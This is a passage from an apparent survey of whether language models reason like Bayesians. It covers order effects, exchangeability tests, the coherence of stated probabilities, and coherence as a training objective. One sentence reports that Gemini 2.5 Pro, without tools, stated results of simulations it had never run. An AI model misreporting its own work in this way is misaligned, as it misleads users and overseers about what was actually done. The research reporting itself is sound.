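*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order of data does affect models' predictions. The study read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from several open models. When asked about a coin flip in 50 different wordings, every model gave heads the higher probability. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even if the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips worked better than stating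 the bias. Three flips markedly improved the predictions, though a gap remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation from Bayesian predictions to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

Their closer look at updating complicates this conclusion. They fitted a rule that keeps a count α for heads and β for tails, multiplies both by a discount factor γ before each new flip, adds 1 to the count for the side that came up, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). If γ = 1 and both counts start at 1, this is Laplace's rule. A smaller γ makes older flips fade. For three of the models they fitted γ both with and without instruction tuning:

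| Model | γ without instruction tuning | γ with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Even the mild discount of γ = 0.88 makes order matter. Starting from counts of 1, five heads followed by five tails give a probability of 0.36 for heads, while five tails followed by five heads give 0.64. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 in both cases. Any other prior over coin biases would also give the same probability for both orders, so a poor prior of this kind can't explain a γ below 1.

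The discounted rule would nevertheless pass the martingale tests. Let s = α + β and let μ = α/s be the current prediction. The expected next prediction is

(γα + μ) / (γs + 1) = μ(γs + 1) / (γs + 1) = μ,

whatever γ is. So a model can do well on Falck and colleagues' short continuations and still depend heavily on the order of its examples.

These discounts were fitted to sequences from a coin whose bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Someone who allowed for such changes would be right to trust recent flips more, so the discounts shouldn't be treated as errors. The experiment shows that the models adapt, but not whether they would discount old flips of a coin whose bias never changed.

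### What an arbitrary order costs

A model can depend on order without predicting much worse than a Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in reply to Falck and colleagues, but its argument has changed a great deal between versions. The first version claimed that transformers minimise the average length of the shortest program that produces the data when their order is given, and that this average is greater than the length when the order is not given. Extra information can't lengthen the shortest program by more than a constant, which undermines that theory. The first version also derived a growth rate for martingale violations and an optimal length for written reasoning, and reported tests on GPT-3. The latest version argues from log loss instead, tests newer open models, and keeps a calculation about position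 only as an illustration.

The new argument starts with a set of examples whose order is irrelevant. Let b be the Bayesian prediction from them, q_g the model's prediction if they come in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over all orders. If the next item y follows b, the model's expected regret in order g is the average under b of log(b(y)/q_g(y)). This logarithm splits in two:

log(b(y) / q_g(y)) = log(b(y) / q̄(y)) + log(q̄(y) / q_g(y)).

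Averaging over y and over the orders gives

average regret = Σ_y b(y) log(b(y) / q̄(y)) + J,

where

J = Σ_y b(y) · [log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)].

The sum on the right of the first equation is the regret of the order-averaged predictor. J is what a user gains by averaging the predictions instead of picking one order at random. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

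Suppose the discounted rule has γ = 0.88 and the only two orders are heads-first and tails-first. Its predictions, 0.36 and 0.64, average to 1/2, the same as Laplace's rule. The averaged predictor therefore has no regret against Laplace's rule, and J equals the whole average regret of 0.059 bits.

Chlon and colleagues prove that the average regret, in nats, is at least half the average squared difference between the predictions for two randomly chosen orders. (For more than two outcomes, the difference is the largest gap in the probability of any event.) In the example, the regret is therefore at least 0.028 bits. The bound also means that a model with very little regret can't have large order effects on typical data.

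This answers the claim that a violation of exchangeability rules out nearly Bayesian prediction, but it doesn't overturn Falck and colleagues' finding. Small errors can add up over a long continuation. An excess of 0.002 bits per item comes to 0.2 bits over 100 items, which allows the model's probability for some event to differ from the Bayesian's by up to 0.26. Regret in this sense is also an average over data from the Bayesian's measure, whereas a model that generates its own data may produce sequences that are rare under that measure.

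### How close the predictions are

Chlon and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, with the Bayesian rule that gives a 1 the probability (n₁ + 1/2)/(n + 1). After four coin flips, the order-averaged predictions of the 7-billion-parameter version had a divergence of 0.011 bits from this rule, and after 256 flips the divergence was 0.002 bits. (The researchers considered only the candidate symbols, and mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid probabilities near zero.)

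They also checked whether a non-Bayesian rule would fit equally well. After four flips, the model's predictions were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian rule than to the relative frequency of ones. After 256 flips the difference was below 0.001 bits, because the two rules then make nearly the same predictions, so only short contexts can show which rule fits the model better.

The model's predictions matched the Bayesian ones much less closely when the task was to predict one digit from another, with a noisy linear relation between them. After four pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions diverged by 0.77 bits from the Bayesian prediction and by 1.43 bits from one based on an ordinary least-squares line. After 16 pairs, the figures were 0.47 and 0.63. The model was closer to the Bayesian prediction in both cases, but 0.77 bits is a large error for a single digit.

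### Where the sensitivity to order comes from

Most transformers receive a signal of each token's position, called a positional encoding. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips with four common encodings and with none. Their design can't register order without an encoding. Without one, the variance of a prediction across reorderings of the same flips was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding. With an encoding, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the encodings introduced only tiny order effects in these networks. Transformers of other designs may be sensitive to order even without an encoding.

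The researchers describe the network without an encoding as exactly exchangeable. This is too strong, because ignoring the order of past items doesn't guarantee exchangeability, as the reversed rule shows. Over sequences of 200 flips, every network's regret was about 0.002 bits per flip when averaged over orders, and between 0.005 and 0.010 bits in the worst sampled order. The researchers treat this gap as the extra loss caused by order, but it differs from J, which compares the averaged predictor with the average order rather than the worst one.

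The researchers couldn't remove the positional encoding from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, so they changed the position numbers. Restarting the numbering within each example reduced the variance due to order by a factor of 21 on a Bayesian prediction task and raised the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. On a control task where the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. So a model that never used position would be worse at tasks that need it.

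They also looked for the two numbers that an exchangeable predictor of coin flips has to keep, the number of ones and the number of flips. A linear formula could recover both almost perfectly from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses these counts, they used activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity from its run on one prompt into its run on another, here with different counts. Copying a small learned component at a late layer restored 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying a random component of the same size restored nothing. This shows that the counts influence the prediction, but it doesn't single out Bayes' rule with a prior over coins, since the reversed rule depends on the same counts.

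### The cost on other tasks

The gain from averaging over orders varies a lot between tasks. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples in 16 orders. Averaging the predictions lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats and made no clear difference to accuracy. The average prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in every order. On multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders lowered the loss from 1.54 to 1.49 nats, again with little change in accuracy.

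A more practical case is answering a question from a set of retrieved passages, which a prompt has to list in some order. On 3,059 such questions, averaging over orders gained 0.104 nats per token for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. So order effects do little harm to predictions in the MMLU test, but this isn't true for every model and task.

### Repairs

Averaging over orders makes a prediction independent of the order of the examples, but doesn't fix every flaw in the prediction. A run of fifty heads has only one order, so averaging changes nothing. The discounted rule with γ = 0.88 still gives tails a probability of about 0.0002, while Laplace's rule gives 1/52, or about 0.019.

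Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, use averaging together with another repair. They state two conditions that exchangeability requires:

- Shuffling the examples in the context doesn't change the prediction.
- If the model makes up answers to additional questions and adds them to the context, its prediction stays the same on average.

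They approximate the former by averaging over shuffled contexts. For the latter, they use only additional questions for which the average prediction barely changes.

Jayasekera and colleagues want to separate uncertainty that more data would remove (epistemic) from noise that would remain (aleatoric). With a known prior over coin biases, this is simple. Before any flips, Laplace's rule has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. If we knew the bias, the uncertainty would be 0.72 bits on average, so the other 0.28 bits are epistemic. A language model has no explicit bias to average over, so they instead measure how uncertain the model still is, on average, after they add made-up answers to the context. For Laplace's rule, the result is 0.918 bits with one made-up flip and 0.874 with two, and it approaches 0.72 as more are added. They prove that this quantity is never below the aleatoric uncertainty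 if the model is exchangeable. For a real language model, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the repairs make it exchangeable.

Martingale posteriors are another way to measure uncertainty, obtained by continuing the data many times. *TabMGP* applies them to TabPFN, a transformer that predicts entries in small tables and whose training tasks treat the rows as exchangeable. Jayasekera and colleagues object that long continuations take a lot of compute and that, without a guarantee of exchangeability, the uncertainty they produce may not match that of any coherent Bayesian model. *TabMGP* avoids part of this objection because it requires only that the predictions converge, but even the reversed rule meets that requirement.

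### Weaker symmetries

Full exchangeability is the wrong standard for data in which order matters locally. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead applies Markov exchangeability to transformers. It calls a model k-Markov exchangeable in context if its P has this symmetry for transitions between overlapping blocks of k items. If the recurrence condition also holds, the model has a unique prior over transition tables.

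This condition allows local patterns but not necessarily fading memory. With k = 1, it requires 0010 and 0100 to have equal probabilities. Exponential smoothing with a fraction of one half, the long-run form of the discounted rule when γ = 1/2, gives them probabilities of 21/1024 and 33/1024. So if a model gives recent flips extra weight in this way, moving from exchangeability to Markov exchangeability doesn't give it a prior.

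Baker and colleagues use the priors recovered from small transformers to find prompts that make chosen kinds of continuation more likely. Their results are mixed compared with a standard search method. They caution that even these purpose-trained networks only approximate such a mixture, and that real-world transformers do so "at best loosely".

### What would settle the matter for a given task

Two checks together establish exchangeability: shuffling the context never changes the prediction, and the next two items always have the same joint probability in either order. For binary items, it is enough for the latter that the next item and the one after it have the same probability of being 1, because

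P(next two are 10) = P(next is 1) − P(next two are 11),

P(next two are 01) = P(the one after is 1) − P(next two are 11).

Both checks are needed, because the discounted rule fails only the shuffling check and the reversed rule fails only the other one. With more than two symbols, one has to compare the joint probabilities of the next two items directly.

A clear failure of either check would show that the language model is not doing Bayesian inference with an exchangeable model on that prompt. It could still be doing Bayesian inference that allows for the data not being exchangeable, and a long, stable record could test this. Suppose someone gives equal prior weight to Laplace's rule and to exponential smoothing with a fraction of one half. After fifty flips of a fair coin, the smoothing rule's total loss is typically about 19 bits higher, so the odds against it are several hundred thousand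 to one, and the person has practically stopped favouring recent flips. A language model that still gave the latest flips much more weight after such a record would not be doing this kind of inference.

If the failures are small, it matters how much they worsen the model's predictions. J measures the part of this effect due to the order of the examples, and the regret of the order-averaged predictor measures the rest. For an application such as the drug trial, one would also have to check long continuations, where small errors accumulate.

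Even if a model passed both checks, we would not know its prior. Aswadi and colleagues study transformers whose prior has two natural candidates, one over the training tasks alone and the broader one from which those tasks were drawn. With an intermediate number of training tasks, a network first predicts as if it had the broader prior and then, after more training, as if it had the narrower one. Both priors are exchangeable, so reordering the data could not reveal the change.

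The pretrained language models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured effect sizes may not hold for newer models. The same checks can still be applied to newer models. Falck and colleagues' test needs only samples of a model's output, so it can be used even if the developer doesn't disclose the model's probabilities.

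## Do a model's answers to different questions fit one probability distribution?

The universal representation guarantees that a language model's next-token probabilities fit a single distribution P, but P is a distribution over texts. If a user asks how likely it is to rain in London tomorrow, P gives the probability of each possible reply, such as "0.60" or "0.70". The number in the reply is a claim about the weather, and the product rule doesn't require it to be consistent with the numbers in other replies.

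Suppose a user asks four questions in separate chats, where A is rain in London tomorrow and B is rain in Paris:

| Question | Most probable reply | Probability of that reply | Probability of all other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is A? | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How likely is B? | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How likely are both? | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| How likely is at least one? | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

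In each row, the probabilities of the replies add up to 1. But the stated probabilities break the addition rule, which requires the first two to have the same total as the last two. The totals are 1.10 and 1.20, so a bookmaker who could trade bets at these prices would be sure to gain 0.10.

Asking all four questions in one chat would not guarantee consistent answers either. P then covers the whole conversation, but it can give a high probability to a conversation in which the four numbers are inconsistent. People often write inconsistent numbers, so a perfect predictor of human writing would reproduce these inconsistencies.

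### Two sets of probabilities from one model

One can also measure a model's degree of belief by the probability it gives the token "yes" after a yes-or-no question, instead of by the numbers it states. These degrees of belief can still be incoherent. "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" are different texts, so the probabilities of "yes" after them under P don't have to add up to 1.

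Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured first-token and stated probabilities in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked about every label and its negation. The probabilities in each pair should add up to 1. The first-token totals were off by 0.293 on average, and the stated totals by 0.122. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation, which puts the total below 1. The stated probabilities tended to total more than 1. The totals from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, were off by 0.064, about five times what its random variation between calls would produce.

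### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero under the rules of probability, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). All four models' sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's do, and the larger models' sums deviated less.

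The pattern depends on how many terms a sum adds and how many it subtracts. Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a model of human judgement in which a person imagines some cases, counts those in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior. With eight cases and a uniform prior, this is Laplace's rule. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(8θ + 1) / 10,

which pulls every answer towards 1/2. The addition rule adds two answers and subtracts two, so the constants cancel. But the probability of A, plus that of "B and not A", minus that of "A or B", should also be zero, and here one constant of 0.1 is left over. A model can therefore satisfy the addition rule on average and still be incoherent.

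Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such rules to forecasts of real events. To compare violations of different rules, they treated a model's forecasts as the prices of a market maker. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ gains log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event and its negation with forecasts p and q, this is

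−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505 and gains about 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. By this standard OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

### Whether updates follow Bayes' rule

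A model conditions P on a context automatically, but its apparent opinions may still change in ways that violate Bayes' rule. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using short texts on topics such as a speaker's favourite author. They measured the odds a model gave to Jane Austen against William Shakespeare before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They also measured how probable that sentence was after each name. If it is four times as probable after "Jane Austen" as after "William Shakespeare", the sentence should multiply the odds on Austen by four.

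The rule can fail because P assigns separate probabilities to a text that puts the author before the preference and a text that puts the preference first. Imran and colleagues defined a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient as the correlation between the expected and observed changes in log-odds, over 6,460 cases. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 15 billion parameters, and it was strongly correlated with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). Every model's odds changed too little, but the coefficient doesn't measure the size of the changes. If a model's changes in log-odds were all exactly half the correct size, its coefficient would still be 1. The study covered only pretrained models with no further training, up to about 15 billion parameters.

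*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model's opinions change while it reasons in writing. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the belief before it. A Bayesian's expected change is zero whatever the current belief, so the slope should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, meaning high beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for opinions from a debating forum. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.6 between two beliefs grows to 0.66 in one step.

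He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and compare it to confirmation bias. Independent errors in the ratings would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain a positive slope. But a model would also have a positive slope if its first opinions were too cautious and reasoning corrected them. In forecasting, steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts, which favours entrenchment for that task. The forum opinions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't be used to choose between the two explanations there.

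### Results for 2026 models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate chat. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. A bookmaker has to trade three tickets to exploit this gap, so the guaranteed profit is 0.0111 per unit staked. By duality, this guaranteed profit per unit staked is also the smallest error that must be allowed in every answer for all of them to fit one distribution. In the rain example, it is 0.025.

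The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence. Its incoherence rose when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%. It almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt.

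*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast for questions about politics, technology and society. Across separate chats, most combinations of model and probability rule had violations in over half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. These models can evidently apply the rules. But a model with its earlier answers in context can make later answers consistent with them, and it might give a different coherent set in another chat, so agreement within a chat doesn't establish that all the answers came from one prior distribution.

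The most recent results come from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one item, newspapers with different track records report on whether a factory will close. Separate calls ask for the probability that it will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

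0.258 · 0.114 + 0.742 · 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer and this kind of sum in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. For some items he used three wordings, to separate a persistent gap from instability:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
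| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives large errors more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. It was statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap. Most of GLM's came from instability, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, but most of Gemini's would remain after averaging.

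All seven models were nearly coherent when the prompt stated every probability and the calculation was simple. The largest gaps arose when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts.

### Does consistency rise with capability?

Within a family of models, larger versions are usually more consistent. Zhu and Griffiths found this for GPT and LLaMA, and Imran and colleagues found it with few exceptions in five families. In Potash's test, Claude Opus did much better than the smaller Claude Haiku. The pattern is less clear between families. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's test, ahead of the newer and more capable Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

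The evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to calculate a posterior from a prior and likelihoods stated in the prompt. They did badly without written reasoning, but with it newer models were almost exactly right when a formula existed. When the problem required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools reported results of simulations it had never run, but with Python it wrote a suitable program. Potash, whose models all reasoned, found no sign that longer reasoning helped. When the same question was worded in different ways, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers. So reasoning may help a model carry out a known calculation without making its separate judgements agree.

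### Agreement and accuracy

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. But answers that all match the true probabilities must be coherent, so if two answers are inconsistent with each other, at least one is wrong.

This partly explains why consistency and accuracy go together. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, the overall violation score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, while violations of the negation rule had correlations of only 0.60 and −0.36. However, better models tend to do better on many tasks, and error rates on a general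 knowledge test also had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 across their 15 models, though the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Potash compares questions within each model, which avoids confounding by differences in general ability between models. Questions with larger gaps also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A large gap is therefore a useful warning that one can compute without knowing the truth, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. When the gap was large, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini, but in only 28% for Haiku.

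Making answers agree may improve them very little, as the earlier calculation with the quadratic penalty showed. Paleka and colleagues tested a repair on forecasts of real events. Their program generated related questions and replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's consistent prices. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rules used for the repair, but it did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

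A model's stated probabilities can also fail by having little to do with its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the probabilities obey the axioms, since an agent may sincerely act on probabilities that break them.

### Coherence as a training objective

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the bookmaker's guaranteed profit as a training penalty. Developers can generate events whose logical relations they know, ask a model about each, and calculate the penalty without waiting for outcomes. If the penalty is zero, the answers fit some probability distribution, so no further test of the same answers could find an incoherence. Because any distribution would give a penalty of zero, Andrews recommends using it only alongside other training signals.

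Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' rules, although the training didn't target consistency. This fits the earlier argument that scoring a model's direct answers pushes them towards coherence. Kim and colleagues targeted consistency directly. They tracked a model's distribution over possible answers as the model conditioned on its own outputs, and reduced violations of the martingale property by fine-tuning.

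A penalty for inconsistency alone could reward uninformative answers, so it helps to score accuracy as well. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) combines the penalty with the Brier score and a third term that keeps the new forecasts close to the originals. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a betting loss as a training objective, and it treats incoherence and hallucination as different kinds of failure. A model could invent facts and still assign coherent probabilities to them.

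*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, January 2026) uses "coherence" in another sense. It defines the coherence of a set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to the set, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. Suppose a model gives two related questions the answers "yes, yes" with probability 0.45, "no, no" with 0.45, and each mixed pair with 0.05. Each matching pair has a coherence of −1.15 bits, and each mixed pair −4.32 bits. Maximising coherence rules out the mixed pairs but leaves the matching pairs tied, so a few correct labels are needed to choose between them.

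Qiu and colleagues choose the set of answers that maximises accuracy on the labelled questions minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of bits needed to describe the set under the model's distribution, and shrinks as the number of labels grows. They prove that maximising coherence amounts to minimising this description length, and that several existing methods by which models improve without outside feedback are special cases. They also prove that, among all penalties of this type, the one based on the best available approximation to the source of correct answers gives the highest lower bound on expected accuracy, in a worst-case, asymptotic sense. Their algorithm searches for good sets by repeatedly picking a question and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others.

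The theory assumes that the joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the questions. This holds for a Bayesian who treats the answers as exchangeable. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is only an approximation for in-context learning and fine-tuning, and measured order effects suggest that the approximation is sometimes poor. They also assume that the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the source of correct answers. If its training text repeats a popular misconception, the answers that fit together best may be those that share it.

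## Does a Bayesian representation describe what happens inside a model?

Suppose two programs use Laplace's rule to predict the next item in a binary sequence after seeing up to 20 items. One looks up the probability in a table with an entry for each of the 2,097,151 possible sequences, including the empty one. The other counts the ones (n₁) and zeros (n₀) as they arrive and calculates (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2). Both return the same probability for every sequence, so every Bayesian description of one program's predictions also fits the other's. For example, a uniform prior over coin biases fits both exactly, so it can't be used to tell which program keeps counts.

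Altering the programs reveals that they work differently. After the sequence 110, the counter stores a count of 2 ones and 1 zero, and both programs predict a 1 with probability 3/5. If an engineer changes the counter's 2 to a 5, its prediction becomes 6/8, or 3/4, and after another 1 it rises to 7/9. If she changes the table's entry for 110 to 3/4, the table's prediction after another 1 is still 2/3, because that prediction comes from a different entry.

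Reading the programs' memory without changing it is less informative. After 20 items, the posterior mean of the coin's bias is (x₁ + … + x₂₀ + 1)/22, which is a linear function of the items. The table program must store the items to find the right entry, so a linear formula can recover the posterior mean from the program's memory even though the program never adds the items up.

### Being representable and having beliefs

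Philosophers face a similar problem with representation theorems about preferences. In the earlier example of Ramsey's method, X has a probability of 0.7 because someone is indifferent between A, worth 7, and a gamble on X that pays B, worth 10, or C, worth 0. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences fit other degrees of belief if one also changes the rule of choice. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that X gets 7.3 and its negation 3.7. These add up to 11, although a certainty gets only 10, so b is not a probability even after rescaling. Now let the person choose the option with the highest value of

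Σ b(s) · u(s) − Σ u(s),

where s runs over the possible states and u(s) is the utility of the outcome in each. The gamble has a value of 73 − 10 = 63, and A has a value of 77 − 14 = 63, so the person is still indifferent. The new value is always nine times the expected utility, so the two rules never disagree about a choice.

Alan Hájek argued in 2008 that acting as if a representation were true of you does not make it true. In his example, a theorist claims that warring voodoo spirits live inside each person, and that a person prefers an option when more of the spirits favour it. This theory can fit the same preferences as expected utility theory, but that is not evidence that the spirits exist. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg added in 2011 that real people violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. Defining degrees of belief as whatever numbers a theorem supplies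 doesn't help either, because those numbers may play no part in producing behaviour.

A softmax output has a Bayesian representation without having to satisfy any axioms, so the point about axioms doesn't apply to language models. Zynda's construction doesn't undermine the next-item probabilities either, because the model outputs them directly. But the model doesn't output a prior over hypotheses or posterior weights. An observer ascribes these to it in one of many possible ways, so Hájek's objection applies to them.

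Interpretivists such as David Lewis and Daniel Dennett reply that to have certain beliefs is to be best described as having them. The best description must do more than fit past behaviour, since a description that invokes the voodoo spirits can do that too. The obvious further requirements are that it be simple and that it predict new behaviour. For 20 items, specifying a prior over fixed sequences takes about a million numbers, which an observer has to work out from the predictions they are meant to explain. A uniform prior over coins can be stated in one short sentence, and an observer who guesses it from the first few predictions can forecast the rest.

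This favours coins over fixed sequences, but it doesn't distinguish the counter from the table. An interpretivist who considers only outputs must say that both have the same beliefs about the coin, the kind of conclusion Block's Blockhead was meant to discredit. An interpretivist who wants to distinguish them can count more things as "new behaviour", such as what each program would do if it were given a 21st item, for which the table has no entry, or if someone altered its memory. Experiments can then address part of the dispute.

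### Bayesian models of human thinking

Cognitive scientists have disagreed over a similar inference. Their Bayesian models describe how people should learn from evidence, and most make no claim about mechanisms in the brain. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, examine how experiments are supposed to confirm such models. In one experiment, children heard a story about an animal that fell ill every day after feeling scared and after a second possible cause that kept changing. The evidence made children more willing to choose feeling scared as the cause. The experimenters compared the share of children who chose each cause with its posterior probability in their model, and reported a good match.

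Eberhardt and Danks object that rational Bayesians would not produce this match. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Anyone who wants to be right should choose the third, which gives a 40% chance of success. If the choices instead split 30/30/40, the average chance is only 34%. So these four claims are inconsistent:

- People learn as Bayesians.
- They choose the best option given their beliefs.
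- The experiment gives them all the same prior and utilities.
- Their choices are distributed like the posterior.

The group's choices could match the posterior even if each child were certain of one hypothesis. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model because they can read its whole distribution at once.

Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looks close to optimal, and that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler non-Bayesian ones. In neuroscience, they found impressive mathematics about how neurons could perform Bayesian computations, but little or no evidence that neurons do so. Small trained networks allow better tests, because experimenters can specify the prior in advance and can record and change every number in the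 network.

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that successful Bayesian models could not show that people are rational, because the models assume that people use approximations. In one model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a rough mental simulation a few times. If 70% of simulations end in a fall and each person runs only one, about 70% of people will say the tower will fall. This would explain why a group's choices match the posterior even though nobody in the group calculated it.

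Shortcuts of this kind can lead to contradictions. In an experiment that Levy discusses, people judged a tower more likely to fall with certain bricks landing in front of others than to fall at all. Defenders of the simulation model explained this by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene.

One reply is that people are at least approximately rational. Levy answers that a method usually counts as an approximation because someone adopts it as a substitute that takes less computation or because its results are close to the correct ones, and that running a few mental simulations typically meets neither condition. Others propose "resource rationality", the view that people make the best use of limited computing power. Levy thinks this changes the subject from whether beliefs fit the evidence to whether a way of thinking serves one's goals. Unlike a few mental simulations, small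 trained networks often come close to the correct results on sequences like those in their training data.

### What close agreement rules out

Close agreement with the posterior predictive can rule out some mechanisms. One experiment in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* tested a transformer with 2.67 million parameters on hidden one-to-one mappings between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, was within 0.003 bits of the exact value on average. The transformer could not have done this by storing every possible mapping, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, far too many for its parameters to hold.

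The network doesn't need a posterior over mappings to do this. After 15 pairs, 120 mappings are still possible, but the right prediction for a new input is 1/5 for each output that hasn't yet appeared, so the network can get it right by excluding the outputs already used. The researchers say that their claim to have found Bayesian inference is about the network's function from inputs to outputs.

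Mechanisms that agree in training can make different predictions under new conditions. In another task from the same work, the intact transformer's error was 0.00008 bits at the training length and 0.029 bits at two and a half times that length. A variant trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longer sequences.

### Belief states in activations

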